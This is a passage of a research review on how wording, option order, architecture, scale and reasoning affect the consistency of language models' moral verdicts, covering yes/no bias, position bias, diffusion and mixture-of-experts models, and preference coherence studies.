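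A pretrained model could therefore already have a lean but be so undecided that the lean hardly affects its answers. Post-training might then make the model more decisive without changing the lean, and the resulting bias would look new. When a case is not close, greater decisiveness shrinks the gap instead. At θ = 0.6, the same change in s reduces it from 10 points to 2. Huang tested only finished models, so this account of training is a hypothesis, and post-training may also change the lean.

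The two groups also studied different biases, and a preference for a sure $3,000 need not have the same origin as a preference for the word "no". They studied different kinds of training too. Exchanging Flan for Tulu-2 changed only the example answers to instructions, so it would not show whether people's ratings of answers cause the moral biases, as Maier suspects.

### Several biases in one answer

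The yes-no bias may have more than one cause. In an ordinary yes/no question, the verdict, the word that expresses it and that word's place in the list of options all change together. Huang separated them by asking whether models approved of an action or opposed it, reversing the printed order of the answers, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang collected 1.35 million answers from ten recent models under 23 settings.

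With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on the usual yes/no comparison, where −1 means always answering "no". Of this, −0.70 was associated with the word and −0.21 with its position. The estimate rests on only part of the planned data. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for affirming or rejecting, so its bias towards "no" probably came from the wording and position of the answers and had little to do with morality.

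GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had the reverse problem. It scored only −0.08 on the usual comparison, but with neutral labels it had a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative verdict. It tended to affirm both that it approved of an action and that it opposed the same action. In the ordinary yes/no format, a bias towards the word "no" may have canceled this out. On a test like the one in the second study by Cheung and colleagues, this model would appear almost unbiased.

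Models' tendency to answer "no" also appears outside moral dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the human tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests, and found that models leaned towards "no" whether it signaled agreement or disagreement. When the experimenters replaced neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" in English, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. A cause that affects only moral judgment could not explain this, so the excess of "no" may come from how models learn to answer questions of any kind. A developer might be able to correct it without changing what the model has learned about ethics.

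### What the origin implies for a remedy

Itzhak and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to address biases during pretraining than afterwards. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because neither Flan nor Tulu-2 was designed to remove the biases. Swapping them changed little, but that doesn't show that training aimed at the biases would fail. Post-training can change much of what a model learned earlier, including its tendency to answer a question with more questions. Consistency training, which rewards a model for giving matching answers to equivalent prompts, is a direct attempt to correct the problem after pretraining.

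A bias from post-training, however, may not be easy to remove. If a tendency towards "no" came from the same examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, removing those examples would also remove the refusals. It might be better to add paired questions in which "yes" and "no" are each correct half the time. Centaur is modest evidence that fine-tuning can avoid these biases, but its training data came from psychology experiments, and it was not built to be a helpful assistant.

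### Models trained by reinforcement learning

The models in both experiments are now old. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 11 billion parameters on example answers. Developers now also train their leading models at length by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is adjusted to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of this training uses mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the result. This longer training might override more of what a model learned in pretraining than 350,000 examples did. It might also make models more decisive and so enlarge the biases on close cases. We can't tell from either experiment which of these happens.

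Huang's results at least show that the newest models still have such biases. Under every setting, at least one component of the bias differed from zero at the 95% level. This alone is limited evidence, because each setting had about a dozen estimates and some would reach that level by chance. But chance cannot plausibly explain components as large as −0.70 and 0.42, and the components were not consistently smaller in newer or larger models.

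Experimenters could look for the origin more directly by saving copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout pretraining and after each step of post-training, then giving them all the same paired dilemmas. Itzhak and colleagues recommend tracking bias scores during pretraining as an early warning. For moral verdicts, experimenters would need to score every checkpoint the same way, to avoid the problem in the 2023 experiment, and to estimate the lean and the decisiveness separately. If the last pretrained checkpoint already had the lean and later ones were only more decisive, the lean would come from pretraining. If the lean first appeared after training on people's ratings, Maier's explanation would gain support. Experimenters could then train two copies of the checkpoint from just before that step, one with the ratings and one without.

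## What a different architecture can and cannot remove

A model's architecture fixes the routes by which one part of a prompt can influence another, and neither pretraining nor post-training changes them. In most current models, these routes differ for the first and second options of a question. A developer can remove that difference by changing the architecture, but this does not remove the effect of rewording an option.

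### Attention and a question with two options

Suppose a patient has recovered fully from a doctor's small mistake, and a prompt asks whether the doctor should (A) tell the patient or (B) say nothing. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the lists layer by layer. The step that moves information between tokens is attention. For each token i, the model computes a score z for every token j it may draw on, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

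wᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ)

The update for token i is an average of information from the other tokens, weighted by w.

In models that write from left to right, a causal mask limits each token's attention to itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next word could copy it from the text ahead. If a prompt lists "tell the patient" before "say nothing", the model processes the first option without any information about the second, but processes the second with access to both. The verdict comes from the last token, which can draw on the whole prompt. Swapping the options changes which one is processed without information about the other, so the computation differs even though the choice is the same.

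Position encoding also makes order matter, because it supplies information about where tokens are, usually through the distance between them. One method, ALiBi, subtracts from each score a penalty that grows with distance. The most popular method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates the lists by an angle that depends on position, and it also tends to favor nearby tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that only the mask and the position encoding can cause position bias in a transformer, because every other operation treats a token the same way wherever it is.

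### How the mask and the encoding produce a bias

A small asymmetry in one layer can grow over many. For example, a prompt might have three tokens, each of which spreads its attention evenly over itself and any tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's content comes equally from all three. In the second layer, it draws on tokens that already contain some of the first, so the shares from the first, second and third tokens become 61%, 28% and 11%. After three layers, they are about 79%, 18% and 4%.

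*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. In a simplified transformer with only attention and a causal mask, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. Letting each token draw only on a window of recent tokens slows the process but does not stop it.

Real models don't go that far. In long prompts, they typically make most use of information at the beginning and the end, and least of what stands in the middle. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the difference to residual connections, which carry each token's list around the attention step and add it back afterwards. They describe a layer as a mixture:

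R = (1 − λ)I + λA

A is the matrix of attention weights, I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged, and λ is the relative strength of attention. With λ = 0.2 in every layer of the three-token example, the tokens' shares of influence after three layers are 19%, 16% and 65%, so the middle token has the least. The mask shifts influence towards the beginning, while residual connections and position encodings that favor nearby tokens shift it towards the end.

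Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predictions of token influence with measurements from pretrained models, across 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections. They also showed that with unlimited layers, all influence still collapses onto the first token unless λ shrinks fast enough for its sum over all layers to stay finite.

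The two theories predict which tokens influence an answer, but not which option the model will choose. If the first option has more influence, the model might be more likely to accept it or more likely to reject it. The theories also leave out training and the content of the prompt, which clearly matter. Changing the prompt can change a model's position bias even when its architecture stays the same. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to multiple-choice questions reduced the bias of almost all the models tested. Adding five examples from the Flan collection that gave only the answers increased the bias in three models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, but it stayed low with five examples that also showed the reasoning.

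Removing the causal mask doesn't eliminate position bias either. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it examined (these models score answers for use in training). DeBERTa, which has no causal mask and attends in both directions, strongly favored the last option, while the others favored the first. This fits the theory that the mask causes the pull towards the beginning.

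### Making a model ignore the order

In 2024, Wang and colleagues removed the dependence on order with PINE, a method that changes attention in an existing model without retraining it. A user marks the segments of a prompt whose order should not matter, such as the two options in the doctor's case. PINE then lets the tokens of each option draw on the other option. It keeps the causal mask within each option, because "the doctor blamed the patient" must not mean the same as "the patient blamed the doctor".

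PINE also replaces the original positions. For each token, it calculates how relevant each option is without using position, and treats more relevant options as nearer. When the token belongs to one of the options, that option counts as the last. Since none of these steps uses the original order, the output cannot depend on it. Wang and colleagues prove this for the case where the change applies in every layer. They tested PINE on tasks such as judging which of two answers is better, where it raised accuracy on reasoning problems by 8 to 10 percentage points, but they did not test moral questions.

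With only two options, a tester can achieve the same invariance by running both orders and averaging:

p̄(a) = ½ [p(a when a comes first) + p(a when b comes first)]

Averaging over every order of k options takes k! runs, so two options need 2 runs and five need 120. Averaging also hides the inconsistency. A model that chooses to tell the patient with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other averages 0.6, although its usual verdict depends on the order. PINE has a similar weakness, because it makes the two verdicts agree without guaranteeing that the shared verdict is the better one.

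The proof also covers only some swaps. If the lines "A: tell the patient" and "B: say nothing" trade places, PINE guarantees the same verdict. But if the letters stay and only the texts trade places, the lines become "A: say nothing" and "B: tell the patient". The proof does not apply here because these are new lines, not the old ones reordered, so a model that tends to answer "B" could still do so. Zhou and colleagues exposed the same gap by swapping texts, letters and whole lines separately.

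### Why rewording is different

Let f(s; x, y) be the probability that a model endorses telling the patient, given the story s and the options x and y in that order. Write a for "tell the patient" and b for "say nothing". A model ignores the order if

f(s; a, b) = f(s; b, a)

Now let a′ be "inform the patient", which describes the same act. A model ignores this change of wording if

f(s; a, b) = f(s; a′, b)

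The first equation does not imply the second. A model could give each option a score g based on its text alone, and choose a with probability g(a) / (g(a) + g(b)). The order of the options cannot affect this model's choices. If g(a) = 3 and g(b) = 2, it chooses to tell the patient 60% of the time. If rewording a lowers its score to 1, that falls to 33%, which reverses the model's usual verdict.

Developers can build in order invariance because a program can list every ordering of the options without understanding them. No program can list every paraphrase, and recognizing one requires a judgment about meaning. A developer could add a step that rewrites all paraphrases of a text into the same standard form, and let the model judge only that form. But this step would have to treat "tell" and "inform" as the same while keeping "killed" and "let die" apart, and people disagree about whether some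 distinctions of this kind matter morally. A language model would probably have to do the rewriting, and such rewriting isn't reliable yet. Gemini's versions of the Reddit dilemmas, for example, contained unintended changes.

A model could still learn to give the same verdict whether a prompt says "tell" or "inform", and many models already do so in easy cases. But an architecture that guarantees one kind of stability does not automatically guarantee the other.

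Researchers disagree about how much wording matters outside ethics. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment with 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. For instance, a program that accepts only one exact answer will mark a correct synonym as wrong. The same doubt applies to moral tests that use a program to sort free-form answers, but less to those that ask for a fixed label.

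### Models that fill in text in flexible order

Masked diffusion models have no causal mask, so their representation of each option in the prompt can depend on the other. They start with the prompt followed by a row of blanks. At each step, the model predicts the contents of all the blanks at once, and the program keeps some of the predictions, usually those with the highest probability. It repeats this until no blanks remain. The model can therefore fill in the end of an answer before the beginning. *From Interface to Inference* (2026) notes that developers have scaled these models from 7 billion to 100 billion parameters.

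The most relevant experiment on moral verdicts is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's, in which many verdicts changed when the explanation came first. If a prompt asks for the verdict first, a model that writes from left to right has to choose one before it writes any reasons. A diffusion model can leave the verdict blank and fill in the reasons first. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps with mathematics. One test had 1,000 problems in which a model had to find numbers hidden in a long text and put them into a formula. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, and for the diffusion model LLaDA-8B under two rules for filling the blanks.

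| Model | Reasoning first | Answer first | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% | 68% |
| LLaDA, most confident blanks first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 17% |
| LLaDA, forced to go left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 26% |

LLaDA filled in the answer to a simple sum after about 10 of its 256 steps, but the answer to the hardest formula only after about 203. Flexible order does not explain all of LLaDA's advantage, however, because it lost much less accuracy than Qwen even when it had to write from left to right. Qwen also started with much higher accuracy, so it had more to lose. The paper gives LLaDA's largest drop as 17% in the table, 14% in the abstract and 4% in the conclusion.

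Training also matters. Dream-7B is also a diffusion model, but its developers started training it from the weights of a left-to-right model. Its accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems fell by about 46% when the answer came first, compared with about 67% for Qwen and only a few percent for LLaDA.

The advantage might not carry over to moral verdicts, because it depends on the model being less confident about the answer than about the reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that it weakened when the two were about equally difficult. A moral verdict may be a single word that the model is confident about from the start, in which case the program would fill it in too early for the reasons to affect it. Yu and colleagues also compared accuracy rather than individual answers, so changes in opposite directions could have canceled out.

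### New sensitivities in diffusion models

Diffusion models still give more weight to some positions than others. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave LLaDA and Dream puzzles whose rule the models had to infer from ten examples placed among 40 irrelevant ones. Accuracy was highest when the ten examples came right before the question, and fell steadily as they moved away. When the experimenters moved the question, the best place for the examples moved with it. The models showed no strong bias toward the beginning, as expected without a causal mask, but they relied heavily on text near the blank they had to fill. In a moral prompt, the fact or option closest to the verdict might therefore have the most influence.

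The number of blanks can also change an answer. LLaDA's accuracy fell as Piskorz and colleagues added more blanks after the question, even though the extra blanks contained no information and the experimenters ignored what the model put there. Dream's accuracy fell by 6 to 8 percentage points with about 20 extra blanks. The effect shrank greatly after further training that rewarded making the same prediction regardless of the number of blanks. Left-to-right models don't have this problem because they don't need to reserve space for an answer in advance.

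The settings for filling the blanks matter too. Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, studied social stereotypes, which is the closest anyone seems to have come to a moral test of diffusion models. They asked LLaDA, a later version of it and Dream questions about two people from different social groups. In half of the questions the text did not contain enough information to choose between the two, so the right answer was "neither". For these they calculated

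bias = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₀)

where n₁ counts answers that follow the stereotype, n₂ answers that name the other person, and n₀ answers of "neither". If a model gives 40, 20 and 40 of these in 100 questions, its bias is 0.20.

Saito and colleagues kept the questions the same and tested 24 combinations of three settings: how many blanks the program fills per step, which ones it fills first, and how long a stretch of text it works on at a time. Every model's bias changed by more than 40% across the combinations, and the order of the models from least to most biased changed too. Additional training lowered the bias on average, but much of the variation remained. At the fastest settings, Dream often failed to answer in the required format, so its scores there are less reliable. Still, two companies could run the same diffusion model at different speeds and get different answers to the same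 prompt. Anyone who measures its flip rate would have to report these settings as well as the temperature.

Comparisons between LLaDA and Qwen can't isolate the effect of architecture, since the two models also learned from different data. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained an autoregressive model and a diffusion model on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories, for the same number of steps and on the same hardware. Of 1,000 stories by the autoregressive model, 99.8% began with the same word. Only 3.3% had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories. Vicentino attributes this to the order in which the models generate text. But the two models ran at different temperatures, and only the diffusion model had a repetition penalty, so these settings may explain part of the gap.

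The diffusion model also had 32% more parameters (163 million against 124 million), and there was only one training run of each kind. Both models are far too small for moral questions, and Vicentino did not test framing. The experiment does show that matching the data is practical at this scale, since each training run took less than two hours.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A less radical change keeps attention and the causal mask but divides other parts of each layer into many small networks, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, so the model needs less computation than a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs in 50 open models.

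They did not mainly count changed answers. Instead, they measured how combinations of words contribute to an answer, and whether those contributions survive a change of format. For two words, the interaction is

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

where v is the log-odds of the correct answer when the model sees only those words of the question. "Green hand" means a beginner, for instance, which neither word means alone, so the pair can have a large interaction. Each model answered multiple-choice questions under five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. The sensitivity score is the average change in the strong interactions from one format to another, relative to their size:

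change = |I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|) / 2)

It is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if its sign reverses. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75.

In these scores, any reversal of sign counts as 2, even if the interaction only moves from slightly above zero to slightly below. Most of the strong interactions also changed considerably even when the model's answer stayed the same. The score is therefore not the rate at which a model flips its answers, though models with higher scores did tend to change their answers more often.

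In the Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen and OLMo families, the mixture-of-experts models were all more sensitive to changes in prompt format than the dense ones. Qin and colleagues report the same result when they compared models that use a similar number of parameters per token, and when they paraphrased or reordered instructions instead. They suggest that a small change in the prompt can send tokens to different experts, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. Models in the same family can also differ in training. For example, the set includes a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen1.5, but its dense Qwen models all come from later generations.

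So far, moral verdicts offer little evidence of a large difference in consistency between mixture-of-experts and dense models. On the Reddit dilemmas, DeepSeek V3, a mixture of experts, changed its verdict slightly more often than the dense Qwen2.5-72B after surface edits and less often after changes of viewpoint. The dense model was therefore not clearly steadier, but the two models differ in so many other ways that this comparison can't settle the question.

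### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a running summary of fixed size, which they update after each token. Order matters in this design too. In the simplest version, the new summary is 0.9 times the old one plus the new input. Reading a and then b leaves 0.9a + b, while reading b and then a leaves a + 0.9b. Real models keep or discard information depending on the input, so they don't necessarily favor the latest text, but they still process the first option before reading the second.

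Experiments support the same conclusion. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports an advantage for early items, and *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports advantages for both early and late ones. Replacing attention with a running summary would therefore not obviously remove order effects.

### The missing moral tests

No one appears to have published a test of moral framing on a diffusion model, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one on a state-space model. Almost all moral tests so far have used transformers that generate text from left to right. Claims about moral framing across architectures therefore rest on inference from other tasks, such as arithmetic, word puzzles and quiz questions.

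The inference from non-moral tasks to moral questions is stronger for order than for wording. Position bias comes partly from operations that work the same way whatever the text is about, so it would be surprising if it didn't affect moral questions too. How strongly a model reacts to a paraphrase depends on what it has learned about the words, so a result from arithmetic is weak evidence of how it will react to "killed" rather than "let die".

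Experimenters could run a first moral test on existing models. Dream-7B was built from Qwen2.5-7B, so they could give both models the same dilemmas with the options reversed, the options reworded, and the verdict placed before or after the reasons. They could also rerun every prompt unchanged to measure how much the verdicts vary by chance. If Dream's verdicts depended less on order than Qwen's but just as much on wording, that would fit the argument from the two equations. But Dream also went through further training, so attributing the difference to the architecture would require matched training runs.

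## Whether scale and reasoning make verdicts steadier

Most new language models are still transformers that write from left to right. They differ from older ones mainly in size, training and how much they reason before answering. If greater size or more reasoning makes verdicts steadier, framing sensitivity could shrink without a change in architecture.

### Choices that fit a single ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that language models develop coherent values as they get larger. The researchers described 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers into a probability that the model chooses one outcome over the other.

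They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. The utility varies randomly from choice to choice, with mean μ and variance σ², so the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the two means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time. When the formula fits a model's choices well, a single ranking with some random variation describes them. The fit improved as models grew.

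Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. No ranking can produce a cycle. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. Cycles became rarer as models' scores on a test of general knowledge rose, and their rate fell below 1% in the largest models.

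This is good evidence that the choices form a consistent ranking, but weaker evidence about framing. All the questions used the same sentence to ask for a preference, and a different sentence could produce a different ranking that is just as free of cycles. Pooling answers from the two option orders also hides order effects, since a model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time and appears indifferent. But the larger models were more decisive and more consistent across variations of the same comparison, so their order effects were probably smaller.

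### Value ladders

A model can rank 500 fixed outcomes consistently and still respond oddly when one of them gets slightly better. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 146 of the same statements. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. A ladder about a generator, for example, could run from a poor one to an excellent one. Human reviewers revised 35 ladders, and GPT-5.5 then checked whether the steps were in a clear order. The researchers kept the 100 that passed.

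They compared every step with 30 fixed statements on related subjects, 20 times each, with the options in each order half the time. One ladder and one fixed statement therefore give a curve of seven win rates. As the steps improve, a coherent model should choose them at least as often as before:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Strict monotonicity is the share of curves that meet this condition. For example, a curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 passes. If the fifth rate were 0.48, the curve would fail, because the fourth rate is 0.50. The table shows the results for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

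| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the score of every model except GLM-4.5, with the largest gains in the GPT-5.4 models. Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger Standard model in both settings, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024 with no reasoning mode, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may itself make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

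The failures contradict the models' own preferences. When the researchers had the models compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models chose the better one at least 90.8% of the time. A model can therefore choose an excellent generator over a good one, yet choose the good one more often when each is compared with the same third outcome. In the terms used earlier, this is a failure of responsiveness, because the model chooses an outcome less often when it improves. The steps also differ in wording, which may be part of the cause.

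Strict monotonicity is a severe test in that a curve fails if it dips at any of its six steps. If a model had an 8.5% chance of dipping at each step, independently of the others, only 0.915⁶ ≈ 59% of its curves would pass, about the same share as for GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. The curves mostly rise. Across all 16 model settings in the experiment, the best-fitting curve that never reverses direction accounted for an average of 93% of the variation in win rates.

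Flat curves pass the test, which makes it lenient in this respect. A flat curve is often the right result, for instance when even the best step is much worse than the fixed statement. But a model that always answered "A" would also pass every time, since it would choose each step in exactly half of the runs. The direct comparisons show that none of the models did this, but flat curves still affect the scores. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's curves passed but only 58.0% had a statistically significant trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Significant trends also became rarer in all three GPT-5.4 models when reasoning was on. Part of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves rather than better-ordered ones.

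A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained passed on 10.1% of its curves, but this score probably understates how orderly its preferences are. The researchers read those preferences from token probabilities, which can differ by tiny amounts where counts of 20 choices would tie. The low score may therefore exaggerate how much of the order comes from post-training.

Ajayi and colleagues also argue that reasoning brings out an order the model already has but cannot create one. Their evidence is that reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Standard's score from 56% to 90% on ladders about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. However, the religion scores come from only one ladder, and the life and species scores from four. The comparison between model sizes is evidence against their claim, since Nano had the lowest score without reasoning and gained the most.

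### How both results can hold

The two experiments differ in how close the options are. Three outcomes drawn from a list of 500 usually have very different utilities, whereas neighboring steps on a ladder have similar ones. If both variances are 0.5 in the formula above, a model chooses the better of two outcomes 99.9% of the time when their means are 3 apart, but only 62% of the time when they are 0.3 apart. So the same model could almost never produce a cycle but still often fail on a ladder. Framing likewise flips moral verdicts most often in close cases.

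The range of models tested also matters. Mazeika and colleagues included models weak enough to choose almost at random, which left much room for improvement. Most of the models in the ladder experiment were recent and capable, and the comparison within one family covered only three sizes. A trend can be clear from the weakest models to the strongest even when a model does worse than a smaller one in the same family.

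*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports the same link between capability and coherence in choices that had consequences. Twenty models repeatedly chose which of two questions, mostly from Quora, they would then have to answer. Models that scored higher on a general index of capability tended to have fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67.

Part of this result comes from position bias. Six of the models strongly favored the first or the second option, and without them the correlation was −0.60. The rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which chance could explain. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, such as those of an engineer or a real estate agent, leaving out seven biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is not distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all the models, because a cycle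 is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable, but in those results capable models may have fewer cycles partly because the order of the options affects them less. This would be a real reduction in one kind of framing sensitivity.

A model can also produce fewer cycles by becoming more decisive. Suppose it ranks x above y and y above z, and follows this ranking in 70% of its choices. It will produce a cycle in 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7 = 21% of triples. If it follows the same ranking in 95% of its choices, the rate falls to about 5%. Wang and colleagues, like Mazeika and colleagues before them, found stronger preferences in more capable models. More decisive models contradict themselves less at random, but framing can affect them more in close cases, as Huang's formula showed.

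The experiment can't separate capability from reasoning either, because the six lowest-scoring models all ran without reasoning, and the six highest-scoring ones all had a reasoning mode that was always on or that the model could use when needed. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgment, but the experiment recorded only which questions they chose, not how steady their judgments were.

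### Paraphrased questions with a right answer

Model size has a clearer effect on how consistently models answer paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including six versions of Qwen 3 with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased each question several times, and automatic checks removed paraphrases that changed the meaning or hardly changed the words. The models answered with as little randomness as possible, so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

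The table shows Qwen 3's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A mismatch means that the original question's grade, such as correct or incorrect, differs from the majority grade across all its versions. The "any disagreement" columns give the share of questions whose versions did not all receive the same grade.

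| Parameters | TruthfulQA, mismatch | TruthfulQA, any disagreement | GSM8K, mismatch | GSM8K, any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 21.9% | 41.1% | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 23.1% | 39.2% | 11.4% | 31.7% |
| 4 billion | 19.0% | 47.4% | 5.7% | 23.1% |
| 8 billion | 15.7% | 31.4% | 4.8% | 20.8% |
| 14 billion | 11.7% | 26.0% | 3.3% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 13.7% | 25.8% | 4.1% | 16.5% |

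Mismatches on the math problems fell by about three-quarters from the smallest model to the largest, but by less than half on TruthfulQA. On both sets, the 32-billion-parameter model had slightly more mismatches than the 14-billion-parameter one. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from flawed paraphrases, since a single one is enough to put a question in the "any disagreement" column. People checked about 1,250 of the paraphrases and found that 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset, meant exactly the same thing as the original.

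Averaged over all four datasets, the Qwen 3 models were also more accurate and more consistent with reasoning turned on, although many answers still changed with the wording. Letting a model rephrase the question before answering had more mixed results. On difficult factual questions, it raised the share of correct answers in six of seven models. For Qwen3 8B, that share rose only from 2.7% to 4.0%, while the share of wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3% because the model declined to answer far less often.

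It is unclear how much of the benefit of size would carry over to moral verdicts. When a question has a right answer, a model that learns it will tend to give it under every wording, so knowing more makes the model more consistent. A dilemma about whether to help a dying mother end her life has no agreed answer. A larger model may understand both versions and still lean different ways depending on the wording. Size should therefore help most with flips that come from misreading the question, and perhaps very little with those that come from a close call.

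Consistency on factual questions does not always reflect knowledge either. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the grades for the smallest Qwen 3 model's answers varied with the wording on only 8.2% of questions, compared with 35.5% for the largest. The smallest model answered none of the original questions correctly, so it had no correct answers to lose when they were reworded.

### Newer releases and moral context

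The evidence on whether newer models give steadier moral verdicts is mixed. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones when a dilemma mentioned benefits, vivid suffering or family ties, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek shifted more. If general progress reduced this sensitivity, both groups should have become steadier, so the difference probably lies in how the companies train their models. But the groups are small, and the models also differ in size and training data.

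For most companies, newer models also broke moral rules less often in the original dilemmas. But that alone probably doesn't explain the decline in the proprietary models, since models that rarely broke rules shifted about as much as the others.

A decline in this measure is not always an improvement, because some added context, such as the further crimes that killing a kidnapper would prevent, is a good reason to reconsider a verdict. A model can be too steady, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in the fintech scenario. A developer who tried to eliminate the shift could worsen this problem while appearing to reduce framing sensitivity.

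The trend also gives little information about order effects and question wording, because Sauter and Schirmer averaged over six forms of each question. A newer model could respond less to the gang's crimes or the hostages' screams and still change its answer when the order of the options changes.

### Turning reasoning on

The most direct way to test the effect of reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, did this with five models and 100 moral scenarios. Each model judged each scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The set included ten scenarios in two wordings each and ten in three versions that differed in a person's background, such as nationality or religion.

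| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed by reasoning (95% interval) | Paraphrase flips in 10 pairs, off / on | Differing verdicts in 10 background sets, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% (0–3%) | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% (0–3%) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% (2–11%) | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 912 | 8% (3–14%) | 0 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
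| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% (4–15%) | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 |

Reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of the verdicts. Some of these changes are probably random, since up to seven of the 100 verdicts also varied between runs in the same mode. The figures show that a model usually reaches the same verdict with and without reasoning, but this could be true whether or not the wording affects that verdict, so they do not measure framing sensitivity.

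The small number of changes also reflects the choice of scenarios. Without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100, so most were not close calls. Many were versions of famous problems such as the runaway trolley. Madur points out that the models were almost certainly trained on discussions of these problems and may be repeating a familiar answer. If so, their stability is shallow, and reasoning would have little to change.

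The ten paraphrase pairs test framing directly. No model changed its verdict on more than one pair in either mode, and Madur concludes that these models are substantially more robust to paraphrase than earlier research would predict. Ten pairs are too few to establish that. If the pairs are independent, a model with a true flip rate of 26% still has about a 5% chance of no flips in ten pairs. A perfect result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound), and one flip in ten with a rate of up to about 39%. Showing by the same standard that the rate is below 5% would take 59 pairs without a flip.

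Reasoning seems to help when background details change, since three models became more consistent and none became less so. But GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each improved on only one set of scenarios, and DeepSeek on two. Some of the changes, such as those to a person's criminal history or occupation, could also be good reasons for a different verdict in certain cases.

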